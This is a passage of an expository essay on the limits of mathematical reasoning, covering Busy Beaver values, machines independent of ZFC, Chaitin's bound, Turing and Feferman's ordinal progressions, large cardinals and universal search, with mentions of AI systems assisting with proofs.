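From 2010 until 2022, the record for a six-state machine that halts was a number of steps with 36,535 digits. In June 2025 mxdys found one that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. Aaronson writes in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the function jumps from the millions to numbers beyond observable reality between five states and six.

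The collaboration keeps lists of the machines that nobody has decided. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the number on 30 October 2026 as 608 if machines known to behave equivalently are counted as one, and 1,303 if each machine is counted separately. There is some disagreement about which count is right. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025), a monthly report, notes that new ways of grouping machines can also shrink the list. In September 2025 one regrouping reduced it from 2,467 to 1,691.

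Some of the remaining machines are cryptids, meaning that whether they halt depends on a number-theory question that nobody knows how to settle. Members of the collaboration identified the best known, Antihydra, in June 2024. Its behaviour comes down to a rule for whole numbers: replace x by 3x/2 if x is even, and by (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. Starting from 8, the rule gives

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, …

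A score starts at 0, rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd one. Antihydra halts if and only if the score drops below 0, which requires more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Eight of the eleven numbers above are even and three are odd, so the score after them is 13.

It looks as though the score will keep climbing. Suppose that each new number is equally likely to be even or odd, and let q be the chance that the score ever falls to one below its present value. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall by one three times over, so

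q = ½ + ½q³.

The relevant solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Falling from a score of *a* to below 0 takes *a* + 1 such drops, and the chance of that is 0.618 to the power *a* + 1. The score has already passed a billion, and Blanchard and colleagues calculate a chance that begins with more than 224 million zeros after the decimal point.

None of this is a proof, because the numbers follow a fixed rule and are not random. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers x by 3x + 1, you always reach 1. Nobody has proved that either. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that poor probability models have predicted that some machines were certain to halt, and people later proved that those machines run forever. At least one six-state machine has an estimated three-in-five chance of running forever, so the odds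 hardly help there.

Antihydra may have nothing to do with incompleteness. There may be a proof in PA that it runs forever, which a better reasoner could find even though people have not. Or it may run forever with no proof of this even in ZFC, and then a better reasoner working within ZFC could not prove it either. Nobody knows how to tell which is the case.

### AI work on undecided machines

Early AI results in this area repeated known proofs. Blanchard and colleagues mention AI systems that proved 58% of the first 100 lemmas in the Coq proof of BB(4). BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) lists Drozd's post of 16 January 2026, *AI Reproduction of Lin's Busy Beaver Proof*, which concerns Shen Lin's 1963 proof of the three-state value. Reproducing that proof fairly tests whether an AI system can carry out such case analysis, but people had been writing about the proof for sixty years.

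A discussion in the Lean community (2026) chat archive raises the same difficulty about Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that had produced proofs for the BB(4) result by February. The person reporting the experiment accepted that the original was in the model's training data and that Claude had recognised the problem without being told. By that person's comparison, all but four of Claude's proofs differed from the originals, and almost all were shorter. Another participant proposed a "Busy Beaver Intelligence Scale", which would rate AI systems by the largest value they could prove.

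Later work dealt with machines that nobody had yet proved either to halt or to run forever. Some of it concerns Fractran, John Conway's programming language, in which a program is a list of fractions. The program repeatedly multiplies its current number by the first fraction that gives a whole number, and halts when none does. BusyBeaverWiki credits Claude Opus 4.6 with proving, in March 2026, that all 140 remaining Fractran programs of size 21 run forever. In October a contributor posted 22 proofs about Turing machines with two states and five symbols, written in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 and the theorem-proving system Aristotle. The list marked them as unofficial until early November, when a separate proof in Rocq confirmed them.

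The number of undecided cases among six-state machines fell from 1,416 to 999 in the nine months to the end of August 2026, and to 608 in the following two months. Antihydra is among those still undecided. According to the wiki's page on BB(6), AI has assisted more with these machines than it did with BB(5), especially with the last thousand. It is hard to say how much of the fall is due to AI, because contributors post the lists themselves without independent checks, and human-designed deciders improved over the same period. One new method from mxdys decided 113 of 1,534 machines at the first attempt.

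### Where ZFC stops

The Busy Beaver number for six states may or may not be possible to determine, but for any fixed system of axioms there is some number of states for which the system cannot determine it. Let F be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic for the second incompleteness theorem, and let M be a machine that goes through all the proofs in F and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Since F is consistent, M runs forever. F cannot prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency.

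Suppose M has m states and F could prove BB(n) = k for some particular k and some n ≥ m. Adding unused states turns M into an n-state machine. F could then prove that M has not halted after k steps, and therefore that M never halts. But F cannot prove that M never halts, so it cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any n ≥ m, which leaves only finitely many values it can prove.

How many it settles depends on how small M can be. Nobody seems to have looked into this for ZFC until *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) described a machine with 7,910 states. Yedidia and Aaronson couldn't design it by hand, so they invented a programming language and wrote compilers to turn programs into Turing machines with as few states as possible. The first result had about 400,000 states, and most of the reduction came from having the machine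 write a program onto its own tape and then run it. Their argument assumed the consistency of a system stronger than ZFC. It also relied on work by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

Stefan O'Rear soon removed that assumption with a machine that simply searches for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The main records since then, from the wiki's longer list, are these:

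| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

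Searching for contradictions in ZF is enough, because any contradiction in ZFC can be translated into one in ZF. Ligocki and House, two members of the collaboration who answered questions about the 432-state machine, describe how to do this. Wade's machine leaves out a further axiom for the same reason.

Ligocki also thought that all the results up to that point could contain small bugs, since the constructions are very technical and he knew of no one who had formally verified one. The wiki now links the machines with 254, 230 and 215 states to formal proofs in Rocq. Claude helped produce all three proofs, and GPT helped with one. AI systems also helped find some of the smaller machines, and the record fell from 432 to 215 states within two weeks in October 2026.

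If ZFC is consistent, a reasoner that never goes beyond it can establish at most 214 Busy Beaver values, of which people have established five. The true limit is probably lower, since the record of 215 states is only the smallest machine found so far. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that ZF does not prove the value of BB(20) and that PA does not prove the value of BB(10). His reasons were that a handful of people working occasionally had already brought the record down from over a million states to under a thousand, and that machines with five or six states were already running into problems like Collatz's. The fall to 215 fits his conjecture, though it is still a long way from 20. The methods in the BB(5) proof would all work within ZF, so the first value that ZF cannot prove lies in the range from BB(6) to BB(215).

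Busy Beaver values are a strict measure of what a reasoner can do, because partial successes do not count. Determining BB(n) requires deciding whether every n-state machine halts, so if ZFC cannot decide even one of them, it cannot determine BB(n) or any later value. ZFC can still decide infinitely many larger machines individually, and a cleverer reasoner may well settle many that a less clever one could not.

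### Chaitin's bound

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found another way to describe the limit, in terms of information. The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a very short program prints it. But there are 2ᴸ strings of length L and too few short programs to print them all, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

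One might therefore expect it to be easy to prove that some particular string has high complexity. Chaitin showed that any given consistent formal system can do this only up to a certain limit. Take a system F and a number L, and write a program that searches the proofs in F until it finds one that some string has complexity greater than L. The program then prints that string. Its length is made up of

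- d bits to describe the axioms and rules of F,
- about log₂ L bits to write down L,
- and a fixed number of bits for the search itself.

If L is large enough, the program's total length is less than L bits. If the program found such a proof, it would print a string that F had proved to need a program longer than L bits. F could also prove that the program prints this string, because each step of the run can be checked in F, and F would then be inconsistent. So a consistent F never proves that any particular string has complexity greater than L, even though almost all long strings do. The limit is only slightly larger than d, the length of F's description.

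For the systems that mathematicians use, d is small. A machine with 215 states is enough to search every proof in ZF. Its table has 430 entries with 861 options for each, so it can be described in about 4,200 bits, or some 520 characters of ordinary text.

Chaitin's result limits only proofs that a string is complex. It doesn't stop a system from proving theorems more complicated than its axioms. PA, for example, proves n + 0 = n for every n, including numbers with a million random digits. The length of a system's description also doesn't measure its strength. In February 2026 Matthew House extended Wade's 432-state machine with the axiom of choice and a statement equivalent to the existence of certain enormous infinite sets. The new machine searches for contradictions in a much stronger system than ZFC, and it has 493 states, 61 more than Wade's.

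A reasoner that keeps to the same axioms therefore reaches a point where more time, more memory and better ideas produce no further Busy Beaver values. To get further, it has to accept something its axioms do not imply, such as a Busy Beaver value itself. Aaronson credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that if an n-state machine halts exactly when a system is inconsistent, then PA together with the true value of BB(n) proves that the system is consistent. Someone who somehow learned BB(215) and added it to PA could thus prove the consistency of ZF.

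The missing information can be short. For suitable programming languages, Chaitin showed that a person who knows the nth Busy Beaver number can compute the next one from a message of about log n bits. Aaronson imagines a wizard who sends the message, and notes that the person would have to trust the wizard. No program can recognise the right message for every n, because it could then try all the short messages in turn and compute the Busy Beaver numbers, which are uncomputable.

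Aaronson leaves open the possibility that, for each n, some axiom about very large infinite sets is strong enough to settle the value of BB(n). But even if such axioms exist, no program could find the right one for every n, because it could then compute BB(n) for every n, which no program can do.

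## Can a reasoner always go further by adopting new axioms?

Some new axioms require almost no further commitment. Anyone who accepts PA as correct presumably also thinks that it is consistent, since correct axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. PA does not prove its own consistency, so one can add this as an axiom, written Con(PA). In the 1951 lecture passage that Franzén quotes, Gödel concluded that nobody can set out a definite list of axioms and rules and consistently claim both to see that it is all correct and to believe that it contains all of mathematics. His reason was that anyone who sees that the list is correct also sees that it is consistent, and its consistency does not follow from the list.

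The enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either, so the step can be repeated:

PA₀ = PA, PA₁ = PA₀ + Con(PA₀), PA₂ = PA₁ + Con(PA₁), …

Each system proves something that the previous one does not. Franzén describes this process in the last chapters of his book, "Iterated consistency", "Iterated reflection" and "Iterated iteration and inexhaustibility".

### Counting past the finite

The process can continue after infinitely many steps. A program can list all the axioms of PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, so together they form a formal system, PA_ω. This system is consistent if all the earlier ones are, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms and so would already exist in one of the earlier systems. But PA_ω cannot prove its own consistency, so adding Con(PA_ω) gives a stronger system, PA_ω+1. Turing (1939) worked out this idea in *Systems of Logic Based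 on Ordinals*.

The subscripts ω and ω + 1 are ordinals, numbers that extend counting past the finite. ω is like a queue with a first person, a second, a third and so on without end. In ω + 1, one more person stands behind all of them. Two endless queues, one behind the other, make ω·2, and an endless series of endless queues makes ω². After that come ω³, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and the first ordinal beyond all of these is ε₀ ("epsilon nought").

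Although one can count up through the ordinals without limit, every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, even one that starts from ε₀. From ω, for example, the first step down must land on a whole number. That number may be a million or a googol, but at most that many steps are left.

Each ordinal gives a stage of the process. A stage that comes directly after another, such as ω + 1, adds a consistency statement, while a stage with no direct predecessor, such as ω or ω², combines the axioms of all earlier stages. A program must still be able to list the axioms, so somebody has to supply a program, called a notation, that describes the ordinal. Notations for ω² or ε₀ are easy to write, but no program can produce notations for all the ordinals that have them, because one can use the output of any program that produces only genuine notations to describe an ordinal beyond all of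 those it reaches.

So a reasoner needs more instruction than "keep going." Aaronson (2017), in *My Big Numbers talk at Festivaletteratura*, advises people naming large numbers to step back when they find themselves repeating the same operation and look for a new one that goes beyond it. That advice applies here too.

### Turing's route to Goldbach's conjecture

Turing proved a theorem that seems to get around incompleteness. It concerns statements that every whole number passes some test a program can carry out, such as Goldbach's conjecture or the claim that a particular program runs forever. Turing showed that every true statement of this kind has a proof at stage ω + 1, for a suitable notation.

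This does not mean that anyone can settle Goldbach's conjecture by going one step past ω. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains why, and shows that a simpler version of the trick works even at stage 0. Let G be the system with all the axioms of PA and, if some even number from 4 upwards is not the sum of two primes, the additional axiom 0 = 1.

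A program can list the axioms of G. It prints the axioms of PA one by one while checking even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and prints 0 = 1 if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, G has exactly the same axioms as PA. If there were a counterexample, 0 = 1 would be an axiom of G, and G would be inconsistent. PA proves this, so adding Con(G) to PA as a new axiom gives a proof of Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines.

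But to know that Con(G) is true, one must know that G is PA, as well as believe that PA is consistent. Knowing that G is PA means knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Turing's proof contains a similar description in the notation for ω, and the infinitely many consistency statements below it contribute nothing. No single notation works for all statements. As Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, such a notation would give a single consistent formal system that proves every true statement of this kind, which the incompleteness theorem rules out.

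### Feferman's theorem

Turing hoped to go further and reach statements such as the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. A program could not refute this by checking a single value of n, because confirming that n is a counterexample would require showing that an endless search for p finds nothing.

For this he used reflection, the principle that whatever a system proves is true. It is stronger than consistency. Its local form adds the axiom "if the system proves A, then A" for each sentence A. Taking 0 = 1 for A gives consistency as a special case.

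Adding local reflection, however many times, never takes one beyond PA together with all the truths of the form "this program runs forever". Each new axiom has the form "if the system proves A, then A". If the system does prove A, then A was already a theorem, and the axiom adds nothing. If it does not, then a program that searches for a proof of A runs forever, and the axiom follows from that fact. Some true statements of the twin-prime type do not follow even from PA and all these truths.

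The logician Solomon Feferman found a way around this in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962). He used uniform reflection, whose axioms concern properties instead of single sentences and have the form "for every number x, if the system proves A(x), then A(x)". Suppose a system proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on separately, but cannot prove that A holds for every number. With the new axiom, someone who can show that all the separate proofs exist can conclude that A holds for every number.

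Feferman proved that this form of reflection, repeated along suitable notations, reaches every true statement of arithmetic. He needed ordinals only up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)), well below ε₀. Pakhomov and his co-authors lower this bound by allowing any ordering that a program can compute. They show that ω + 1 is enough for any true statement with at most three alternating phrases ("for every … there is … for every …"), which includes the twin prime conjecture if it is true. In general, ω^n + 1 is enough for 2n + 1 such phrases, and they prove this bound is the best possible of its kind.

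The same problem arises here, since recognising a suitable notation is at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some single paths through the notations reach all the truths of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains that identifying such a path is harder than identifying those truths.

Pakhomov and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a negative result. With artificial notations, even the deepest truths of arithmetic come early, so the number of rounds of reflection it takes to reach a truth is not the measure of depth one might have hoped for. They quote Franzén, who called the theorem a "dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic". He meant that what a consistency or reflection axiom proves depends on how one describes the system as well as on its axioms.

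The measure does work with natural notations. Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions*, contrasts Turing and Feferman's approach of choosing a path with a later approach of fixing a well-behaved ordering in advance and extending the system step by step along it. The later approach gives precise comparisons between systems. It also describes what a cautious reasoner could actually do, since each step needs only confidence in the previous system and in the ordering. But a program could carry out all the steps along any fixed ordering, so the result is a formal system that is itself incomplete.

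### Goodstein's sequences

The truths that consistency statements add are mostly about formal systems, and few mathematicians would miss them. Logicians have therefore looked for statements that might interest people for other reasons. One of the best known is a theorem Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944.

We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents the same way, so that 35 becomes 2^(2² + 1) + 2 + 1. Then we replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in the same way with powers of 3, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1 again, and carry on. Starting from 3, this goes as follows.

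| Base | Value | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first step, 2 + 1 becomes 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. In the second, 3 becomes 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. That 3 is smaller than the base, so changing the base no longer affects it, and subtracting 1 at each step brings it to zero.

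The sequence that starts from 4 looks very different. Since 4 is 2², the next value is 3³ − 1, or 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. The sequence eventually reaches zero, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits, and anyone who calculated only the first few thousand terms would conclude that it grows forever. Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches zero whatever number it starts from.

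The proof uses the ordinals in the last column of the table, which come from replacing the base in each value with ω. Changing the base from 2 to 3 leaves the ordinal unchanged, since ω replaces either base, but subtracting 1 always lowers it. Starting from 4, the first three ordinals are ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. The values may grow enormously, but the sequence must end because the ordinals keep decreasing, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

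All these ordinals are below ε₀. PA can prove that countdowns end from any particular ordinal below ε₀, but it has no single proof for all of them. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. As the starting number increases, the number of steps grows faster than any function that PA can prove has a value for every input. For any single sequence, calculating every term gives a proof in PA that it ends, though the calculation starting from 4 would not fit in the universe.

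Paris and Leo Harrington found an earlier example in 1977. It is a small variation on the finite form of Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees that any large enough collection contains an orderly group. For example, any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Paris and Harrington numbered the members of the collection and required the orderly group to have at least as many members as its smallest number. The group {3, 7, 20} is large enough, but {4, 7, 20} would need a fourth member. PA proves the finite form of Ramsey's theorem but not this variation.

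The Paris-Harrington statement and Goodstein's theorem are each equivalent to the claim that every program PA proves to halt does halt. PA cannot prove this claim, but adding one round of uniform reflection to PA is enough to prove both statements. ZFC also proves them, and most mathematicians would accept its proofs without noticing that the proofs go beyond PA.

The graph minor theorem of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, which combinatorialists use in their work, is a stronger example. According to the theorem, any infinite list of finite networks contains one that can be turned into an earlier one by deleting points and links and merging linked points. Harvey Friedman, Robertson and Seymour showed in 1987 that the theorem cannot be proved in a system considerably stronger than PA, although it too has a proof in ZFC.

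### Very large infinite sets

Going usefully beyond ZFC requires bolder axioms. The main candidates are large cardinal axioms, which assert that infinite sets of certain enormous sizes exist. The simplest asserts that an inaccessible cardinal exists. Taking all the subsets of a finite set, or combining finitely many finite sets, never produces an infinite set. Likewise, an inaccessible cardinal, which is larger than the first infinite size, can't be reached from smaller sets by taking all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them.

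If an inaccessible cardinal exists, the sets built before reaching it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC among themselves, so ZFC is consistent. A proof in ZFC that such a cardinal exists would therefore let ZFC prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent. Mahlo, measurable, Woodin and supercompact cardinals have more technical definitions, and the axioms asserting that they exist are stronger still, in that order. ZFC with a later axiom on this list proves the consistency of ZFC with an earlier one. Logicians call this ordering consistency strength.

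Logicians can construct artificial systems that are not comparable in this ordering. But in the panel discussion *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (Feferman, Friedman and colleagues, 2000), the set theorist John Steel observes that the extensions of ZFC that arise naturally all seem to be comparable, and that large cardinals provide the scale, even for extensions that appear unrelated to them. One example is the claim that the usual notion of length can be extended to every set of points on a line. Adding this claim to ZFC gives a consistent theory exactly if adding the existence of a measurable cardinal does.

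Because natural extensions of ZFC line up by strength, the stronger of two proves every statement of arithmetic that the weaker one does, and some more. Steel says of a wider class of statements that "we know of only one road upward". On this evidence, two reasoners who extended ZFC separately in natural ways would agree about arithmetic, though one might know more than the other.

Large cardinals also settle much older questions. In the early twentieth century, Henri Lebesgue and Nikolai Luzin studied projective sets, which are built from simple sets of points by repeatedly projecting them, as a solid casts a flat shadow on a wall, and taking complements (all the points outside a set). They wanted to know whether every projective set has a well-defined length or area. ZFC decides almost nothing about this after the first few rounds of construction.

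The answer came from infinite games, in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. Donald Martin and Steel proved that if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, then for every projective set one of the players has a winning strategy. It follows that all projective sets have a well-defined length or area. Steel thinks this theory answers all the classical questions about projective sets.

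### Reasons for believing an axiom

None of these axioms is automatic in the way that Con(PA) is. Gödel distinguished two kinds of reason for accepting one. An intrinsic reason is that the axiom extends an idea already present in the existing axioms, as he thought the axioms for Mahlo cardinals did. An extrinsic reason is that the axiom has so many good consequences that we should accept it as we would a well-established theory in physics.

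Extrinsic reasons for accepting an axiom can resemble a successful prediction. Steel gives an example that Martin had pointed out. Martin first proved that one player always has a winning strategy in a simpler class of games, those based on Borel sets, by assuming that a measurable cardinal exists. He later confirmed this result with a more complicated proof that used only ZFC.

A strong new axiom can also contradict the existing ones. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed a kind of cardinal larger than any then under study. By 1971 Kenneth Kunen had proved that its existence contradicts ZFC, so a reasoner who had added Reinhardt's axiom to ZFC would have ended up with an inconsistent system, in which every statement can be proved.

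### The continuum hypothesis and the question of fixed rules

Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that adding the usual large cardinal axioms to ZFC does not settle the continuum hypothesis. This gap seems different in kind from the earlier ones, because stronger axioms of the same sort do not fill it. The four members of the 2000 panel disagreed about what this means.

Feferman thought that the continuum hypothesis is "inherently vague". He regarded the whole numbers as a definite structure, about which every statement is true or false. But the hypothesis is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, and he did not think that this notion could be sharpened without changing it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had just announced million-dollar prizes for each of seven unsolved problems, and the continuum hypothesis was not among them. As a test, Feferman asked whether you would feel confident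 telling the institute that it had made a mistake. Steel replied that the problem was unsuitable for a prize because nobody is likely to solve it in one uncontroversial step, and that this makes it more interesting.

The philosopher Penelope Maddy thought the panel should have asked whether mathematics would benefit from new axioms, not whether it needs them, since mathematics did not need non-Euclidean geometry when people invented it. She saw no need to decide whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer in some independent world of sets. She argued that set theorists may choose axioms to suit their purposes, just as mathematicians in the 1870s shaped the definition of a group without first asking what was already part of the concept. Feferman objected that this makes the justification for an axiom depend on whatever mathematicians happen to want at the time.

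The axiom V = L settles the continuum hypothesis and nearly everything else in set theory. It says that every set appears at some stage of a process that adds only sets definable from earlier ones. Gödel introduced this process and showed that the continuum hypothesis holds for the sets it produces. Most set theorists reject V = L because it rules out measurable cardinals. Steel explains that someone who believes in measurable cardinals can interpret everything a believer in V = L says as being about only the sets this process produces. No translation works in the other direction, so adopting V = L settles questions mainly by limiting which ones can be asked.

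Friedman, the fourth panellist, pointed out that most mathematicians use set theory only to make their work rigorous. He thought that if they cared about independence at all, V = L would suit them best, because it removes the complications that set theorists enjoy.

More recent work has developed the two main positions. W. Hugh Woodin, who once argued that the continuum hypothesis is false, has since looked for a single best description of the universe of sets, which he calls Ultimate L. It would have the orderly structure of L but allow all the large cardinals, and the continuum hypothesis would be true in it. The programme depends on unproved conjectures. In 2024 Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke described a new kind of large cardinal, the exacting cardinal, and showed that one of these conjectures fails if exacting cardinals are consistent with certain other large cardinals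 in the right arrangement.

Joel David Hamkins argued in 2012 that there is no single universe of sets. Cohen's method of forcing extends one universe to a larger one, and from any universe one can reach another in which the continuum hypothesis is true or one in which it is false. Set theorists have worked in both kinds for decades. Hamkins thinks that if someone proposed an "obviously true" axiom that settled the matter, set theorists would not accept it as obvious, because they know from experience what the universes where it fails are like. In his view, the detailed knowledge of how the continuum hypothesis behaves across universes is already the answer to it.

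Whether the rules of mathematics are fixed therefore depends on which rules are meant. Woodin and Hamkins would agree on whether a given text is a proof from given axioms, but the choice of axioms can change. The natural stronger axioms have so far agreed about arithmetic, so a reasoner who adopts them learns more about the same numbers. They do not agree about the continuum hypothesis, and a reasoner who adds it to ZFC may be choosing which subject to study rather than discovering a fact. More intelligence might help a reasoner choose well, but there is no agreed way to judge the choice.

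### How weak the usual axioms can be

In practice, hardly any mathematicians encounter these limits. Feferman estimated that 99% of mathematicians work on subjects unrelated to logic, and that their results fit easily into ZFC and mostly into much weaker systems. He wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that the prize problems would need anything beyond ZFC. Steel agreed that famous questions such as Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis can probably be settled in ZFC, but called this an educated guess. If either conjecture were false, a finite calculation would refute it, so a proof that ZFC cannot settle it would also prove it true.

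In 1999, Friedman made the much bolder conjecture that every theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, that is only about finite objects, such as whole numbers or finite networks, has a proof in elementary function arithmetic (EFA). EFA is far weaker than PA. It has addition, multiplication and powers, but allows induction only for properties that one can check by a search of limited size.

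EFA proves that 2ⁿ exists for every n, but not that a tower of n twos does. It therefore cannot prove some well-known theorems about finite objects. One is Endre Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a standard tool in combinatorics. The lemma guarantees that any large network can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random. In 1997 Timothy Gowers proved that the number of parts can be as large as a tower of twos whose height grows with the accuracy required. A system slightly stronger than EFA, but still far weaker than PA, proves the lemma. A single theorem like this in the *Annals* would refute Friedman's conjecture as he stated it, but not the broader idea that such theorems need only weak axioms.

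Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder test. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in the *Annals* in 1995, draws on methods that Alexander Grothendieck developed using an axiom equivalent to the existence of arbitrarily large inaccessible cardinals. Friedman notes that many algebraic geometers use this axiom freely for convenience, although they know ZFC is enough for their concrete purposes. Colin McLarty has since shown that systems much weaker than ZFC can support Grothendieck's general methods. Nobody has yet written out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in PA, let alone in EFA.

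Friedman has also spent much of his career looking for simple statements about whole numbers that do need large cardinals. At the panel he presented what he called Boolean relation theory. The question is whether, for any two functions on the integers that grow at a certain rate, there are three infinite sets of integers that stand in a given relation to one another and to the values the functions take on them. There are 2⁵¹² statements of this form. Friedman reported that one of them is equivalent, over a weak system, to the claim that whenever ZFC together with Mahlo cardinals proves that a program halts, the program does halt.

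Feferman replied that such a result shows only that the statement needs this claim, not that the cardinals exist. Steel thought this distinction was empty. He said that accepting what an axiom implies about whole numbers while rejecting the axiom is like holding that there are no electrons but that ordinary objects behave as if there were.

Friedman predicted in 2000 that within twenty years these results would affect virtually every area of mathematics, and that mathematicians would give full credit for theorems proved with large cardinals. This has not happened, and ZFC is still the standard outside set theory. Even in 2000, he thought it reasonable to expect that ZFC could settle every open problem in discrete mathematics already stated in the literature. If his conjecture about the *Annals* is right, the axioms needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem fit on a single page, yet mathematicians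 took more than 350 years to find a proof.

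## If the axioms stay fixed, what can a better reasoner do that a slow search cannot?

Mathematicians seldom add axioms, so a better reasoner would normally have to show its advantage using the same axioms as everyone else. One objection is that it could have no advantage, because a program without any insight can eventually prove every theorem of ZFC. The program goes through all possible texts in order of length, checks each one, and prints the last line of every text that is a proof in ZFC. A reasoner that keeps to ZFC, however intelligent, cannot prove anything that this program does not.

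A slow search would eventually find any proof that a better reasoner could, but it could take far too long. Suppose proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols. A text of 1,000 symbols fills less than half a page, yet there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ such texts, or about 9 × 10¹⁶⁹⁸. *Long and short proofs* (Calude and Staiger, 2022) gives a crude estimate of 10⁸⁰ particles of ordinary matter in the universe. If each particle were a computer that had checked a billion billion texts a second since the Big Bang, together they would by now have finished all texts of up to 68 symbols. Computers a million times faster would have reached 71 symbols.

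A less naive program would write only lines that follow from earlier ones. It would still have several choices at each line, so the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the length of the proof.

### Universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a theorem that seems to make cleverness unnecessary for search problems, in which a program can quickly check a proposed answer, as it can with proofs. As *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) states the theorem, every search problem has an algorithm that is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor and a modest amount of added time. Levin did not explain how to construct the algorithm, but the idea is simple.

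Instead of searching through proofs, the algorithm searches through programs that might produce one. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that numbers all programs and runs them one step at a time in this order:

1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 5, …

Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on. Whenever a program outputs a text, the algorithm checks whether the text proves the statement, and stops if it does. Suppose program k is a brilliant method for finding proofs. It gets one step in 2ᵏ, so universal search takes about 2ᵏ times as long as that method would alone, however hard the theorem is.

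The factor is also usually enormous. In Levin's version it is 2 to the power of the program's length in bits. If a 30-bit program finds a proof in one second, universal search may need 34 years. For a one-megabyte program, which has eight million bits, the factor has 2.4 million digits. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) studied whether this exponential dependence on program length could be replaced by a milder one.

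Hutter's own algorithm avoids the large factor. For any well-defined problem, it takes at most five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves it, plus additional terms. It spends a tenth of its time searching through proofs for one that shows some program always gives the right answer within some time limit. It spends another tenth calculating these time limits, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit so far. When multiplying large enough matrices, it would find methods faster than the textbook one, including any that nobody has discovered yet.

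But one of the additional terms is a constant that Hutter admits is tremendous. If the shortest proof that the best program works is *l* bits long, the constant is more than 2 to the power *l*. For a proof of 1,000 symbols in the 50-symbol alphabet, that is again more than 10¹⁶⁹⁸ steps. The constant is so large because the algorithm still includes the slow search through all texts.

Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that the constants in universal search have to be so large. Human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. This makes him suspect, though he calls it "just a feeling", that brains contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He measures how hard a proof is to find by adding the length of a program that produces it to the logarithm of the program's running time,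 and taking the smallest total over all such programs. By this measure, a short proof can be harder to find than a long one.

Levin also asks whether the hardest kind of search problem has a method that no rival can beat by a factor of ten on infinitely many cases. The question is still open. If such a method exists, any given rival could beat a reasoner using it by that factor on only finitely many problems. That would be a kind of limit on improvement, although those finitely many problems might include all the ones people care about.

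Experts have been wrong before about where such ceilings lie. Levin recalls that Andrey Kolmogorov challenged mathematicians to prove that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as the school method does. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method instead. To multiply 10a + b by 10c + d, the school method uses the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba noticed that

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd,

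so three products are enough. If one splits long numbers in half and applies the trick again and again, million-digit numbers need about 300 times fewer multiplications of single digits.

### Short theorems with long proofs

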